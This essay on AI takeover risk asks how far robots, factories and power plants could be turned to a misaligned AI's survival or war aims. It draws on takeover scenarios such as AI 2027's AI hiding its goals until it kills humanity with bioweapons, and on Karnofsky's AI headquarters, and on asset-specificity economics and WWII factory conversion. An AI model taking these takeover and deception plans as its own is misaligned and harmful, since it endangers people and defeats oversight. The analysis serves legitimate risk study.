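# How Convertible AI-Built Industry Is to a Misaligned AI's Own Ends

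## What an AI would want industry for

The same robots and machine tools in an automated factory can make dinner plates or artillery shells. Binder (2026) ends *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* with this example. He expects a large buildout of robots, factories, power plants and chips once AI can do the cognitive work that people do. The ordinary purpose of this buildout would be to make people richer. The convertibility of AI-built industry is the extent to which the same equipment would serve an AI system with ends of its own.

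A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Capital goods are things used to produce other things, such as machine tools, power plants and chips. Consumer goods are things that people use up or enjoy, such as food, clothing and entertainment. An AI has little use for a dinner plate but could make good use of the press that stamps it. Convertibility, also called fungibility, is how much of an asset's usefulness survives when someone switches it to another use, and how fast and at what cost that happens. General-purpose capital, such as a robot arm that can weld in the morning and pack boxes in the afternoon, can do many jobs with little change, while special-purpose capital, such as a bottling line, does only the job it was built for.

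Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the usual reason for thinking that a misaligned AI would want industry. Agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over humans as a means to their goals, whatever those goals were. Industry is a large part of power in the physical world. But an AI that wants to outlast people needs different equipment from one that wants to defeat them, and an AI with a project lasting decades can be much less selective about equipment than either.

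### Surviving without people

AI systems run on chips in buildings, and people maintain both. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that to keep running without those people, AIs would need robots that could repair and eventually replace the power supply and the structures around the chips. To multiply, she writes, they could at first shrink their software to fit more copies on the same hardware. When they could shrink it no further, they would need more hardware, which would mean mining high-purity quartz, making it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and constructing new buildings and power sources.

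So the assets that matter most for an AI's survival are power plants, the grid, repair robots and the factories that make spare parts, and in the longer run mines and chip factories, while weapons contribute nothing. An essay from the research group AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's economy would probably doom itself too, because people run the power plants and make replacement parts.

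The list gets shorter if some people remain alive and can be put to work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra raised the possibility of an AI population that relies on millions of robots and only a few thousand people, who wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI tells them. Lee thought this arrangement was possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he put the number of people far higher, perhaps in the tens of millions. He said that if the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be standing at that mine. Their disagreement matters for convertibility because an AI does not have to convert a machine for any task it can get people to do, whether by hiring, tricking or forcing them.

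### Prevailing in a conflict

How much industry an AI needs to win depends heavily on how it fights. In a long war between armed forces, industrial output matters. Binder says that military power still rests on industrial capacity and that an automated economy would out-produce any rival in every kind of weapon, from shells to drones. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode from the research organization Forethought, makes the stronger suggestion that twice a rival's GDP could amount to a thirty-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. For such a war, the AI needs arms factories, or factories it can convert to arms production before the war ends. Speed of conversion therefore matters more here than anywhere else, since a plant that takes two years to retool would be almost useless in a six-month war.

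A sudden strike needs much less. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, considered what could kill everyone, which is a stricter test than victory. He and his colleagues concluded that the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads could not. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. It could also make the planet too hot to live on by releasing a few hundred megatons of very strong greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that industry produces in a year.

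These routes require very different capital. Making the greenhouse gases would require industrial-scale chemical plants, running long enough that somebody might notice. Pathogens would require a laboratory, a means of distribution, and something that can hunt down survivors. Vermeer found extinction very hard to bring about, though not impossible, and listed the ability to carry on without human support among the things an AI would need. An AI that only wanted to disarm or confine people could skip the hardest steps on his list. It would still risk a conflict, though, and AI Impacts points out that both sides in a conflict can lose.

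### Projects that run for decades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional but detailed forecast in which people lose control of an AI. The AI then covers the Earth with data centers, laboratories and particle colliders, and launches trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the sun. Work on that scale requires capital that can produce more capital, such as mines, energy, machine tools and construction robots.

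A project lasting centuries does not require capital that converts quickly. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, argues that an AI in this position would be in no hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. It could melt down the bottling line and start again. The size of the industry it inherits would also matter little over that time, though it would matter a great deal in a war. If an automated economy doubles its output roughly every year, as Binder calculates, starting with ten times as much equipment saves a little over three doublings, or about three years.

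### Suitability and direction

Arguments about AI and industry often conflate two separate questions. Suitability is whether an asset can physically do the new job. Direction is whether the AI can make the asset do that job and stop others from interfering.

A data center suits a misaligned AI as well as anything could, because it is built to run AI, but its owners can switch it off. A misaligned AI with complete command of a bottling line would get only bottles from it. Counting every robot in the economy as the AI's own assumes that the AI directs them. It is equally a mistake to treat equipment as safe because a company holds the keys today, since the AI might be able to steal the keys or persuade the company to hand them over.

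An AI may also be able to run more than people have given it to run. Cotra imagines an AI that could operate a power plant through robots, in a world where companies have left the physical work to people. If the people died, the AI might struggle to build the robots in time, even if it had the skill to run the plant and the generators suited its needs.

### Out-numbering and out-resourcing people

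Much of the worry about AI and physical resources goes back to Holden Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky assumed AIs of roughly human ability and asked how many there would be, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence that invents overpowering technology.

His answer rests on the difference between the computing needed to train an AI model and the computing needed to run it. He supposed that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could instead use that amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the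 US armed forces, reserves included, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and run more copies of themselves.

The conclusion depends on how much more computing it takes to train a system than to run a copy of it. If a system took a thousandth as much computing to train and no less to run, the same calculation would give about 300,000 copies, enough to staff a large company but not to form a rival civilization. More chips would make up the difference, which is one reason the chip buildout matters to the argument.

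Karnofsky grants that the AIs' position is harder because people could unplug their servers. He replies that they would need one or more "AI headquarters", property they control where they can safely run servers and factories and build robots and military equipment. They might get it through human allies who rent the buildings, or by faking ordinary work on a company's own machines. A fairly modest site could house an enormous population of AIs. The AIs he describes lack safe premises far more than they lack suitable equipment, so in the terms above his argument is mostly about direction. He says little about which machines they would then need or where they would find them.

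### The race ending of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues fill that gap with a scenario in which people supply the machines. In one of its two endings, the United States keeps racing China, and the fictional company OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-5, that conceals its real goals. In December 2027 it advises the country's most powerful politicians and military leaders, and within a few months most senior officials will trust it. It could perhaps manage a coup already, but people could still cut its power, and they have the nuclear weapons and the lead in physical equipment. It waits because it prefers a reliable success to a quick one.

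In AI 2027, Agent-5 convinces the US military in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, free of red tape, where AI plans production. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and displaced workers build the factories, following instructions on smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and some makes weapons, but most of it builds more capacity. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. The scenario's historical model is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Here, existing factories switch to making robots, which then help build better factories. The young robot economy depends heavily on the human economy for shipments and for equipment it can cannibalize.

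In 2029 the two AIs make a private bargain under cover of a peace deal and hand over to a joint successor, Consensus-1, which again waits. By mid-2030 its factories and solar panels are spreading over prairies and icecaps, and the remaining people are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, drones kill the survivors, and the robots go on to colonize the solar system.

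AI 2027's summary says that the United States builds robots so that the AI can operate more efficiently, and that the AI releases a bioweapon only once there are enough of them. The new drones and missiles also play a part, since the arms race is the excuse for the special economic zones, and by 2029 everyone knows that resistance would fail. But there is no war. Pathogens do nearly all the killing, and making a million robots a month lets the AI do without people afterwards. If a takeover would happen this way, counting the factories that could make weapons would miss most of the danger, and it would be more useful to ask how much of the upkeep of chips and power still needs human hands. AI 2027 was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and it describes much of the result as guesswork, so it is better evidence that such a sequence is coherent than that it is likely.

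### Whether the kind of industry matters

On one view, any economic growth eventually becomes AI power, even if it starts with products like dinner plates. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers the point at which the production of AI, from chip factories to power plants, would go faster with no people involved. She argues that machines capable of this would have such a wide range of physical skills that they would beat people in practically any physical contest an outsider could judge, from mining ore to blowing something up.

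The opposing view is that the kind of growth matters. Binder's description of an economy growing as fast as it can gives this some support, because such an economy makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, and very little for people to consume. An economy that put more of its output into homes and meals would have less that an AI could use, at least for a while. But Binder also says that the same machines, materials and robotic labor could make homes just as well as factories, so an AI could use the plant that made a house even if it had no use for the house.

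Others doubt that existing industry matters much, because a very capable AI would build its own. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a sequence in which AI first directs human workers, then physical labor is fully automated, and finally nanotechnology arrives, with the amount of physical labor ultimately doubling in days. In her debate with Lee, Cotra allowed that small, self-replicating, partly biological machines might come before a world full of robots. Lee thought that enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but that it might take a different technological paradigm and decades of development. Even in Cotra's scenario, the AI starts in a data center and directs people and robots in laboratory research, so it would still need some ordinary equipment at first.

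## How convertibility is measured

Economists have long studied a version of this problem under the name asset specificity, where high specificity means low convertibility. A firm buying a machine wants to know how much of the price it could recover if its plans changed, and so does the bank that lends against the machine. Oliver Williamson, who made asset specificity central to the theory of why firms exist, defined it in 1985 by how far other users can put an asset to other uses without losing productive value.

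Benjamin Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, illustrates the idea with Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its capacity in 1919 to make car bodies for General Motors. If General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched that capacity to another carmaker immediately or without cost, even though the plant would still have been making car bodies. So an asset can be tied to one customer as well as to one use. Williamson's definition covers both, but an AI that takes over a factory may change the user without changing the use. Peter Klein (2007), in *Plasticity and Asset Specificity*, discusses plasticity, a related concept that concerns only use. Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward gave that name to the range of uses open to an asset's owner.

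### What closed aerospace plants got for their machines

Ramey and Shapiro (2001), in *Displaced Capital*, followed the equipment of three aerospace plants in southern California that closed when military orders collapsed after the Cold War. They recorded the price and buyer for more than 20,000 lots, from milling machines to cafeteria chairs, which sold for a total of $18.7 million. For 129 of the more valuable lots they also had the original purchase price, so they could compare the sale price with the replacement cost, adjusted for inflation and age.

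On average, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. The discount was larger for more specialized equipment. It was 42 percent for forklifts, 63 percent for ordinary machine tools and 84 percent for profilers, which are machines at least 75 feet long that move large sections of wing or fuselage to the cutting area. Two very large items that needed costly disassembly sold at a discount of about 96 percent.

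Ramey and Shapiro explain the losses by treating a machine as a bundle of features, only some of which matter to its next owner. One of their examples is a wind tunnel that could produce 270-mile-per-hour winds. A company outside the aerospace industry bought it and rented it out for $900 an hour to customers such as bicycle-helmet designers and architects. Most of them needed only low speeds, so the high top speed that had mattered a great deal in aerospace was worth nothing to them.

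Other aerospace firms bought 24 percent of the equipment by value, about 30 times the industry's share of US equipment investment. Metalworking and machinery firms took 28 percent, and dealers took 23 percent, some of which they probably sold back to aerospace. These sales suggest that the equipment was specialized to aerospace, but only partly. Equipment in other industries may be more specialized. One auction expert rated aerospace ten out of ten for how easily its capital sells to other sectors, and gave steel a two.

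### Recovery rates across industries

Kermani and Ma's *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* uses bankruptcy filings to cover more of the economy than three plants can represent. A US company that reorganizes under Chapter 11 bankruptcy keeps operating, but it must estimate what its assets would sell for if it closed, usually assuming the sale takes six months to a year. Professional appraisers commonly inspect the assets to make these estimates. Kermani and Ma collected about 400 estimates filed between 2000 and 2018 and divided each liquidation value by the asset's book value, which is its cost less depreciation.

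In the average industry, plant and equipment would sell for an estimated 35 percent of its book value. Lyondell Chemical expected less, $1.6 billion for plant and equipment with a book value of $9.4 billion. Among the industries that an AI would need, the rate was 50 percent for electricity and gas, 43 percent for primary metals, 36 percent for machinery, 35 percent for electronic equipment and 31 percent for metal mining. These figures are appraisals, but they agree fairly well with the results of actual auctions. For machinery and equipment in the industry that Ramey and Shapiro studied, the rate in Kermani and Ma's data is 32 percent.

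Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, dispute the data set's high recovery rates for intangible assets such as patents and licenses. They attribute these rates to money recovered from assets that were never on the balance sheet. Kermani and Ma's figure of 140 percent for intangibles in the food industry does seem to have this problem. The criticism does not cover machines and buildings.

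Kermani and Ma then looked for what makes physical assets hard to resell. They measured how much the equipment costs to ship, how fast it depreciates, and how much of its production cost goes to design, which they used as a stand-in for customization. Together with the share of equipment in an industry's fixed assets, these measures account for a little under 40 percent of the variation in recovery rates between industries. They estimate that the average recovery rate would rise by 12 percentage points if transport were free, by 11 if equipment never depreciated, and by 58 if none of it were customized.

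The last number is rough because it comes from extending a straight line nearly four standard deviations beyond the average industry. Still, customization matters so much more than the other two that the order is probably right. Capital is tied to its present use mostly because somebody designed it for that use, so an economy that built general-purpose robots instead of bottling lines would be more convertible at the same size. Some firms already pay for this flexibility. Managers at a car plant told Ramey and Shapiro that they had paid 10 or 15 percent more for machine tools they could easily reconfigure.

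### Counting the industries that use an asset

Another approach counts an asset's potential users instead of using prices. Kim and Kung (2013), in *Asset Redeployability, Economic Uncertainty, and Corporate Investment*, used official US accounts for 1997 that break down the capital spending of 123 industries into 180 types of asset. They scored each type by the share of the 123 industries that use it, counting an industry as a user only if it accounted for at least 0.1 percent of total spending on that type. Truck trailers score 0.65, meaning about 80 industries use them, and oil and gas wells score 0.02. Kim and Kung set the score to zero for assets that are custom-made by nature, such as new plants and custom software.

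An industry's redeployability index is the average score of the assets it buys, weighted by what it spends on each:

index of industry *j* = Σ (share of *j*'s capital spending that goes to asset *a* × score of asset *a*)

If an industry spent half its capital budget on truck trailers and half on wells, its index would be 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.02, or about 0.34. Actual industry indexes range from 0.12 to 0.68, with a mean of 0.41. Law firms and other services rank near the top because they buy offices and computers, while oil extraction, airlines and much of manufacturing rank near the bottom.

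The index does predict how managers behave. After shocks such as the 1990 Gulf crisis and the attacks of September 11, firms with less redeployable assets cut their investment more, which makes sense if they expect trouble reselling what they buy. It is less clear whether the index predicts resale values. *The Asset Redeployability Channel* (Kim and Kung, 2017) reports that more redeployable assets have higher recovery rates, but Kermani and Ma found that the index did not seem to explain the rates in their data. They point out that few industries use ships and aircraft, which are mobile and last for decades, while nearly all use computers, which lose value quickly. The scores also depend on how finely statisticians divide the asset categories. If the accounts listed food plants and chemical plants separately, each would have fewer users than "manufacturing structures" has now.

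The index also counts every industry equally, which is a weakness when measuring an asset's usefulness to an AI. Being useful to law firms raises an asset's score as much as being useful to chipmakers does. An AI that wanted to keep its hardware running would care about only a handful of the 123 industries.

### What a resale discount mixes together

When a machine sells for 28 cents on the dollar, the 72 percent discount overstates how much of its ability to cut metal it has lost. Part of the discount has physical causes. The machine has to be removed and shipped, it may not fit the next plant's layout, its parts may be worn, and some of its features may be useless in the new job. The rest comes from the market, where buyers may be few, the seller may be in a hurry, and nobody outside the plant knows the machine's condition for certain.

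In the working-paper version of *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro model a firm selling specialized equipment when there are few buyers. The price depends on how specialized the equipment is, but also on how thin the market is and how impatient the seller is. Their auction data fit the model. Equipment that one plant sold privately over four months fetched about 55 percent more than comparable equipment at its public auction. That plant's owner had plenty of cash and sold 32 percent of the equipment to other aerospace firms, which generally paid the most. A heavily indebted owner with apparently similar equipment went straight to public auctions and sold less than 5 percent to aerospace firms. Doubts about quality probably mattered little in these sales, because the plants sold everything they had and the industry maintained its equipment well.

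The prices aerospace firms paid help estimate how much of the resale discount comes from market conditions. Ramey and Shapiro's estimates imply that, for a typical machine tool, a buyer outside aerospace paid about 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost and an aerospace firm about 40 cents. The aerospace firm could use the tool for its intended work, so a change of use cannot explain its 60-cent discount. The buyer's transport and reinstallation costs explain some of the discount. Much of the rest presumably arose because the industry already had more machine tools than it needed.

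At Ramey and Shapiro's request, the economist Todd Pulvino fitted a similar model to 391 sales of used airliners from a period when airlines were expanding and there was no glut of planes. He found no significant discount beyond the effect of age. But these planes were still used for flying, and Ramey and Shapiro suggest that a plane bought for another purpose, such as use as a diner, would sell for much less.

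An AI that already ran the plants would avoid most of the market losses. It would not need to find a buyer or satisfy creditors, and it would know the condition of each machine from having operated it. It would still have the worn parts, the wrong layout and the useless features, and it would have to remove the equipment unless it could convert the plant in place. Power stations are the extreme case. Kermani and Ma's figure for electricity and gas companies is 50 percent, but a power station does not lose half its output when control of it changes, and an AI that wants electricity has no reason to convert it. Kermani and Ma also found that the typical bankrupt firm was worth about twice as much running as in pieces. An AI in charge of a running firm would keep the organization that a break-up destroys, at least for work similar to what the firm already did.

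Resale discounts probably understate how convertible industry would be in an AI's hands, though there is some evidence against this. Adjusting for Kermani and Ma's physical measures alone brings the average recovery rate up to about 100 percent, so market conditions seem to explain little of the discount. Recovery rates also rise by only about 1.5 percentage points when an industry's sales grow 10 points faster. But Kermani and Ma note that a heavily customized machine has few possible buyers, so their customization measure must also capture some of the market's effect.

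A more serious problem is that a resale price reflects the best use any buyer can find for a machine. More than a thousand buyers bought equipment from the three aerospace plants, and each item tended to go to someone who had a use for it. An AI with a single goal can use a machine only for that goal, so the resale price would overstate the convertibility of a machine that is valuable to others but useless to the AI.

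### The usable stock

The remedy is to estimate a separate recovery fraction for each end. The recovery fraction is the share of an asset's original productive value that remains after its owner moves it to a new use. One workable way to estimate it is to divide the cost of purpose-built equipment that would do the same work for the new end by the cost of replacing the asset. A machine tool that would cost $100,000 to replace and could do the work of a $60,000 purpose-built arms lathe would have a recovery fraction of 0.6 for arms.

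Kermani and Ma calculate a firm's liquidation value by multiplying the book value of each type of asset by its recovery rate and adding up the results. The same sum, with recovery fractions for a chosen end in place of resale rates, gives the usable stock:

*U*(*e*) = Σ *q*ₐ × *r*ₐ(*e*)

Here *q*ₐ is the quantity of asset type *a*, valued at replacement cost, and *r*ₐ(*e*) is its recovery fraction for end *e*. Each recovery fraction also needs a conversion time, which is the time from the decision to change an asset's use to useful output in the new use. If the AI faces a deadline, the sum should include only assets it can convert in time.

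Suppose an economy has $100 billion of capital in four types of asset, and an AI might want to use this capital either to keep itself running without people or to make weapons for a war. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Asset type | Quantity ($bn) | Recovery fraction, survival | Usable stock, survival ($bn) | Recovery fraction, war | Usable stock, war ($bn) | Conversion time, war (months) |
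|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants | 40 | 0.90 | 36 | 0.20 | 8 | 1 |
| Machine tools | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.80 | 16 | 9 |
| General-purpose robots | 10 | 0.80 | 8 | 0.60 | 6 | 4 |
| Bottling lines | 30 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | | 55.5 | | 33 | |

For survival, the power plants are worth more than all the other assets combined. For war, the machine tools rank first and are worth twice as much as the power plants, although their dollar value is half as large. If the war will last only six months, the machine tools and bottling lines no longer count as usable, the usable stock falls from $33 billion to $14 billion, and the power plants rank first again. A single convertibility score for each asset, like Kim and Kung's, could not reproduce these changes in ranking.

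The formula covers suitability but not direction, so it counts machines that the AI may never control. It also adds up assets as if each worked independently, but one missing part can idle a whole factory.

Conversion time is the hardest quantity to estimate from resale studies. At one plant Ramey and Shapiro studied, the owner decided to close about 13 months before the sales began, and another plant held auctions over a year and a half. They have no data on how long buyers then took to put the machines to work, though they guess that many were running within a few months. Most of the time they describe went to winding down a business and finding buyers, which an AI already in charge could skip. Wartime retooling, in which factories changed their products without changing owners, is a closer comparison.

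## How civilian industry has been turned to weapons

American factories made about 2.5 million cars in 1938, a million more than the rest of the world combined, and practically no military equipment. Four years later almost the whole industry was filling war orders. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek 2026), a study for the US defense research institute CSBA, follows the change largely through official wartime histories. The change began with a long quarrel over how much of the industry could convert.

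### Reuther's plan for 500 planes a day

In December 1940, a year before the United States entered World War II, the union leader Walter Reuther proposed that the car industry use its idle capacity to build 500 fighter planes a day. He estimated that the industry left half of its maximum capacity unused over a year, and he believed that all of that unused capacity could be converted to making planes (Reuther 1940, *Speeches; Aircraft Production*).

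*The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan* (Clark, 1942), an article in Harper's Magazine, describes Reuther's plan to build planes in car factories. The companies would keep their basic machines, such as lathes and presses, and fit them with new dies, jigs and fixtures, which shape the metal or hold it in place. A press that stamps fenders can stamp other parts if it is big enough and has the right die. Skipping the 1942 car models would free 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics to make the new tooling. Reuther also wanted the companies to pool their machines and workers, with labor, management and government running the pool together. He thought the first planes could fly in six months.

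William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who was helping to run the government's production effort, largely agreed about wings and fuselages. But he insisted that very little of the existing plant could make parts for aircraft engines. Figures in Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, suggest why. The connecting rod of an Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations to make, compared with 25 for a Cadillac's, and the Allison's cylinder block had 17 pieces, while the Cadillac's had one.

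C. E. Wilson, who ran General Motors by 1942, made a broader objection in *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson* (1942), the transcript of a public argument with Reuther. He said the plan never specified the plane's size, armament or engine power, so nobody could have worked out which machines would be suitable. He also thought very few of the industry's large presses would suit aircraft.

Both sides cited percentages in their arguments. The table lists these alongside two figures for what the industry later did, although the five numbers do not all measure the same thing.

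| Who or what, and when | Share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car makers, December 1940 | 10–15% | Facilities that could serve defense | Clark |
| Alex Taub, automotive engineer, October 1941 | 50%, perhaps 70% in some areas | Facilities that could serve defense | Clark |
| Reuther, before Pearl Harbor | 85% | Machinery that was convertible | Clark |
| Production plans, October 1941 | 38% | The industry's defense work planned for converted car plants | Wanek |
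| The industry, July 1942 | 95% | The industry working on defense | Wanek |

Clark thought the argument over percentages was nearly meaningless because neither side had said what the plants were supposed to convert to making. If the Army had wanted millions of trucks, practically all the machinery could have been used. Converting it to make machine guns or cartridge brass would have been much harder. His point also applies to an AI, which is why we need to estimate a separate recovery fraction for each of the AI's ends.

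The people giving the numbers also had their own interests. Wanek reports that Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, later told a Senate committee that the car makers had supplied inaccurate data on what they could convert. No direct evidence shows that they did this deliberately, but the committee noticed that the companies changed their position only once government limits had made it impossible to keep building cars. Clark calls Reuther's figure of 500 planes a day ridiculous, since Detroit lacked some of the necessary machine tools, and supposes that Reuther picked it to get attention.

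Clark thinks the plan failed because of the companies' fears, not because of the machines. The companies feared that pooling would give competitors their engineering secrets and that joint management would put the union in charge of the factories. If he is right, the question of who would control the factories mattered at least as much as whether the machines were suited to the work.

### What the car plants could make

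Conversion went best where the new product resembled the old one. Trucks and jeeps came mostly from converted plants, according to Wanek, and car plants also made many components for tanks and aircraft assembled elsewhere. Aircraft engines required far more new equipment. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make them, and Chrysler needed more than 7,000 for its engine plant in Chicago and still lacked a quarter of them in late 1943. The big engine programs cannot have fit Geschelin's January 1942 description of car plants converting with virtually no new machine tools.

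Tanks also needed new buildings. The Army first turned to locomotive makers, who were used to building a few large machines at a time, and then to Chrysler, which ran the new Detroit Tank Arsenal at government expense. The arsenal needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures before it could make its first model. The United States built 88,410 tanks during the war, about 47,000 of them in plants that car companies operated. Three-quarters of those 47,000 came from two new plants, the arsenal and one that General Motors' Fisher Body division ran. That share somewhat overstates what the new plants did, because the arsenal gradually shifted to assembling components that other factories had made.

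*From Building Buicks to Bombers During WWII* describes a visit by officials from the aircraft maker Grumman to a General Motors assembly plant that was to help build their torpedo bomber. They found a huge building full of equipment that was useless for making aircraft. The plant could finish a car every 60 seconds because its floor was filled with machinery used only to make cars. General Motors could still contribute the building, the workforce and its skill at organizing production as a continuous flow. Sometimes a firm needed to contribute only a skill. Thorpe, in *The American Warfare State*, lists a Connecticut piano company that made gliders.

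For heavy bombers, the government mostly paid for new plants. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, Ford's factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, was at first supposed to make 100 sets of parts a month for B-24 bombers that other companies would assemble. The revised plan was for 150 sets and 200 complete planes. Chrysler's engine plant in Chicago cost $173 million and had as much floor space as the entire US aircraft engine industry had at the start of 1941. The government provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion that went into aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

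By October 1941, planners had assigned 62 percent of the car companies' defense work to new government-funded plants. The old plants could probably have done a larger share, but in 1941 they were still making cars.

### How long the change took

Car production stopped in February 1942 and resumed in October 1945, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*. Wanek reports that the industry's defense work grew by 46 percent in the first two months after the stop, and that nearly all of the industry was on defense work by July. So it took about five months to clear the lines and start other work. Reaching high output took longer. American tank production, from car companies and others, was about 4,000 in 1941, 25,000 in 1942 and 29,500 in 1943.

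New plants took even longer to reach production. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* records that none of the new combat-plane factories authorized after June 1940 had produced a plane by the attack on Pearl Harbor, and that none reached full production before 1943. Existing aircraft plants, which their owners had enlarged, made most of the planes in the first year of the war. In December 1942 the new bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at a fifth of capacity or less. The Detroit Tank Arsenal was faster. It was built between September 1940 and April 1941 and was fully operational in early 1942.

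A shortage of machine tools caused much of the delay. About 200 small firms made most of the country's supply, and many were reluctant to expand for a boom that might end in bankruptcy. Delivery took six to twelve months, and manufacturers often placed orders only when they already needed the tools. Some companies hoarded tools that other plants were waiting for. Surpluses appeared in 1942, however, and were substantial by mid-1943.

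Changes to the weapons also took time. Ford spent 48,000 engineering hours and 290,000 hours of retooling labor on 372 modifications to the first B-24 design. It learned to build the bombers in batches, finishing a run of the old version while it prepared the line for the next.

On this timetable, an AI that began converting a car industry on the first day of a six-month war would get trucks and some components from it, but hardly any heavy bombers.

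### Soviet tractor works

The Soviet Union planned for conversion in peacetime. Its military was calculating wartime tank capacity by the early 1930s, and in June 1940, a year before the German invasion, the leadership decided to have the tractor plant at Chelyabinsk in the Urals make tanks. WW2DB's *Chelyabinsk Tractor Plant file photo* reports that the complex built 18,000 fighting vehicles and 48,500 tank engines between 1941 and 1945.

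Those totals are weaker evidence about tractor machinery than they seem. The workforce at Chelyabinsk more than doubled, to 60,000 by 1944, so the plant was greatly expanded as well as converted. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* reports that the United States also sent Soviet factories thousands of machine tools for making trucks, tanks and other equipment. Inventing Europe's *The largest convertibles ever* calls the belief in quick conversion of tractor lines somewhat exaggerated. A famous plant in Stalingrad made parts for the T-34 tank, but tank making was generally a separate industry. After the war, American policymakers used the belief in quick conversion to justify trade embargoes.

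In a postwar assessment, the CIA judged that Soviet factories then building locomotives and other heavy equipment could quickly return to making tanks because they had made them during the war.

From 1939, the United States tried to give companies a little of this experience through "educational orders", small contracts that let a company work out how to make a weapon before anyone needed it in quantity. The gunmaker Winchester estimated that such an order brought full production of the M1 rifle forward by a year. But two educational orders for tanks achieved very little. An AI that helped design factories could similarly prepare them for a second product by favoring layouts and tools that suited both products.

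### From weapons back to civilian goods

The car companies quickly went back to making cars. The government began letting firms test civilian models and retool in the summer of 1944, and car production resumed within about two months of Japan's surrender. Chelyabinsk made its first postwar tractor in 1946, the same year it stopped making weapons. In both cases the managers already knew how to make the civilian product and had buyers for it.

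Plants that had always depended on military orders had no civilian product to return to when the Cold War ended. Many of the machines from the aerospace plants that Ramey and Shapiro studied went to civilian uses, but the plants themselves closed. Car makers had worried about a smaller version of this problem in 1940, when one reason they gave for avoiding defense contracts was that the new tools and buildings would be of little use to them in peacetime.

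Converting factories back to civilian production could matter as much to an AI as converting them to weapons. If it won a conflict by using its machine shops to make shells, it would then need those shops to make spare parts for power stations, but it might have worn out or scrapped the tooling for those parts.

### Shared inputs

When the car makers agreed in 1941 to reduce their output for the coming year, Time reported that the cut would free resources for defense including 1.38 million tons of steel (nearly 2 percent of US capacity), 29,000 tons of copper and 70,000 skilled workers. The mills that had supplied the car plants could supply arms plants without being converted themselves.

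Economists trace such connections with input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief, who developed the technique, helped apply it to disarmament. Scientific American's *The Economic Effects of Disarmament* uses it to forecast how sales and jobs would change if governments spent their military budgets on other things.

The calculation starts from the fact that each industry's output goes partly to other industries and partly to final buyers, such as households and the armed forces:

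*x* = *Ax* + *d*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry and *d* lists what final buyers take. Each entry in the table *A* is the amount of one industry's product that another industry needs to make a dollar's worth of its own. Solving for *x* gives the total output that a given set of final purchases requires:

*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d* = *d* + *Ad* + *A*²*d* + …

The total output needed to fill an order includes the goods themselves, the inputs to those goods, the inputs to those inputs, and so on. In *The Role of Interindustry Studies in Economic Intelligence*, a CIA paper, Allen calculates that an order for $1 million of aluminum products raises total output by $2.5 million, including $479,000 of primary aluminum, $111,000 of industrial chemicals and $64,000 of electricity. Producing the aluminum takes the same smelting and power generation whether it is used for bombers or saucepans.

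Disarmament or rearmament replaces one set of final purchases with another. Suppose a government moves $1 million of spending from tanks to tractors, and $1 million of either product requires $300,000 of steel, directly and indirectly. Tank assembly falls by $1 million and tractor assembly rises by $1 million, but steel output does not change. The more upstream inputs two products share, the more the adjustment falls on the last few stages of production, where the specialized plants are. In a war economy, an AI would have to do most of its converting at those stages.

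The method has weaknesses for this purpose. It usually assumes that every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, and Allen warns that errors in the data can be as large as the indirect effects analysts want to measure. Its broad categories can also hide important differences. Cars and tanks were both made of steel, but nine-tenths of a tank's components used high-grade steel with extra alloying metals, which were scarce. In November 1942, more than 10,000 American tanks were delayed by a shortage of alloy steel for their tracks.

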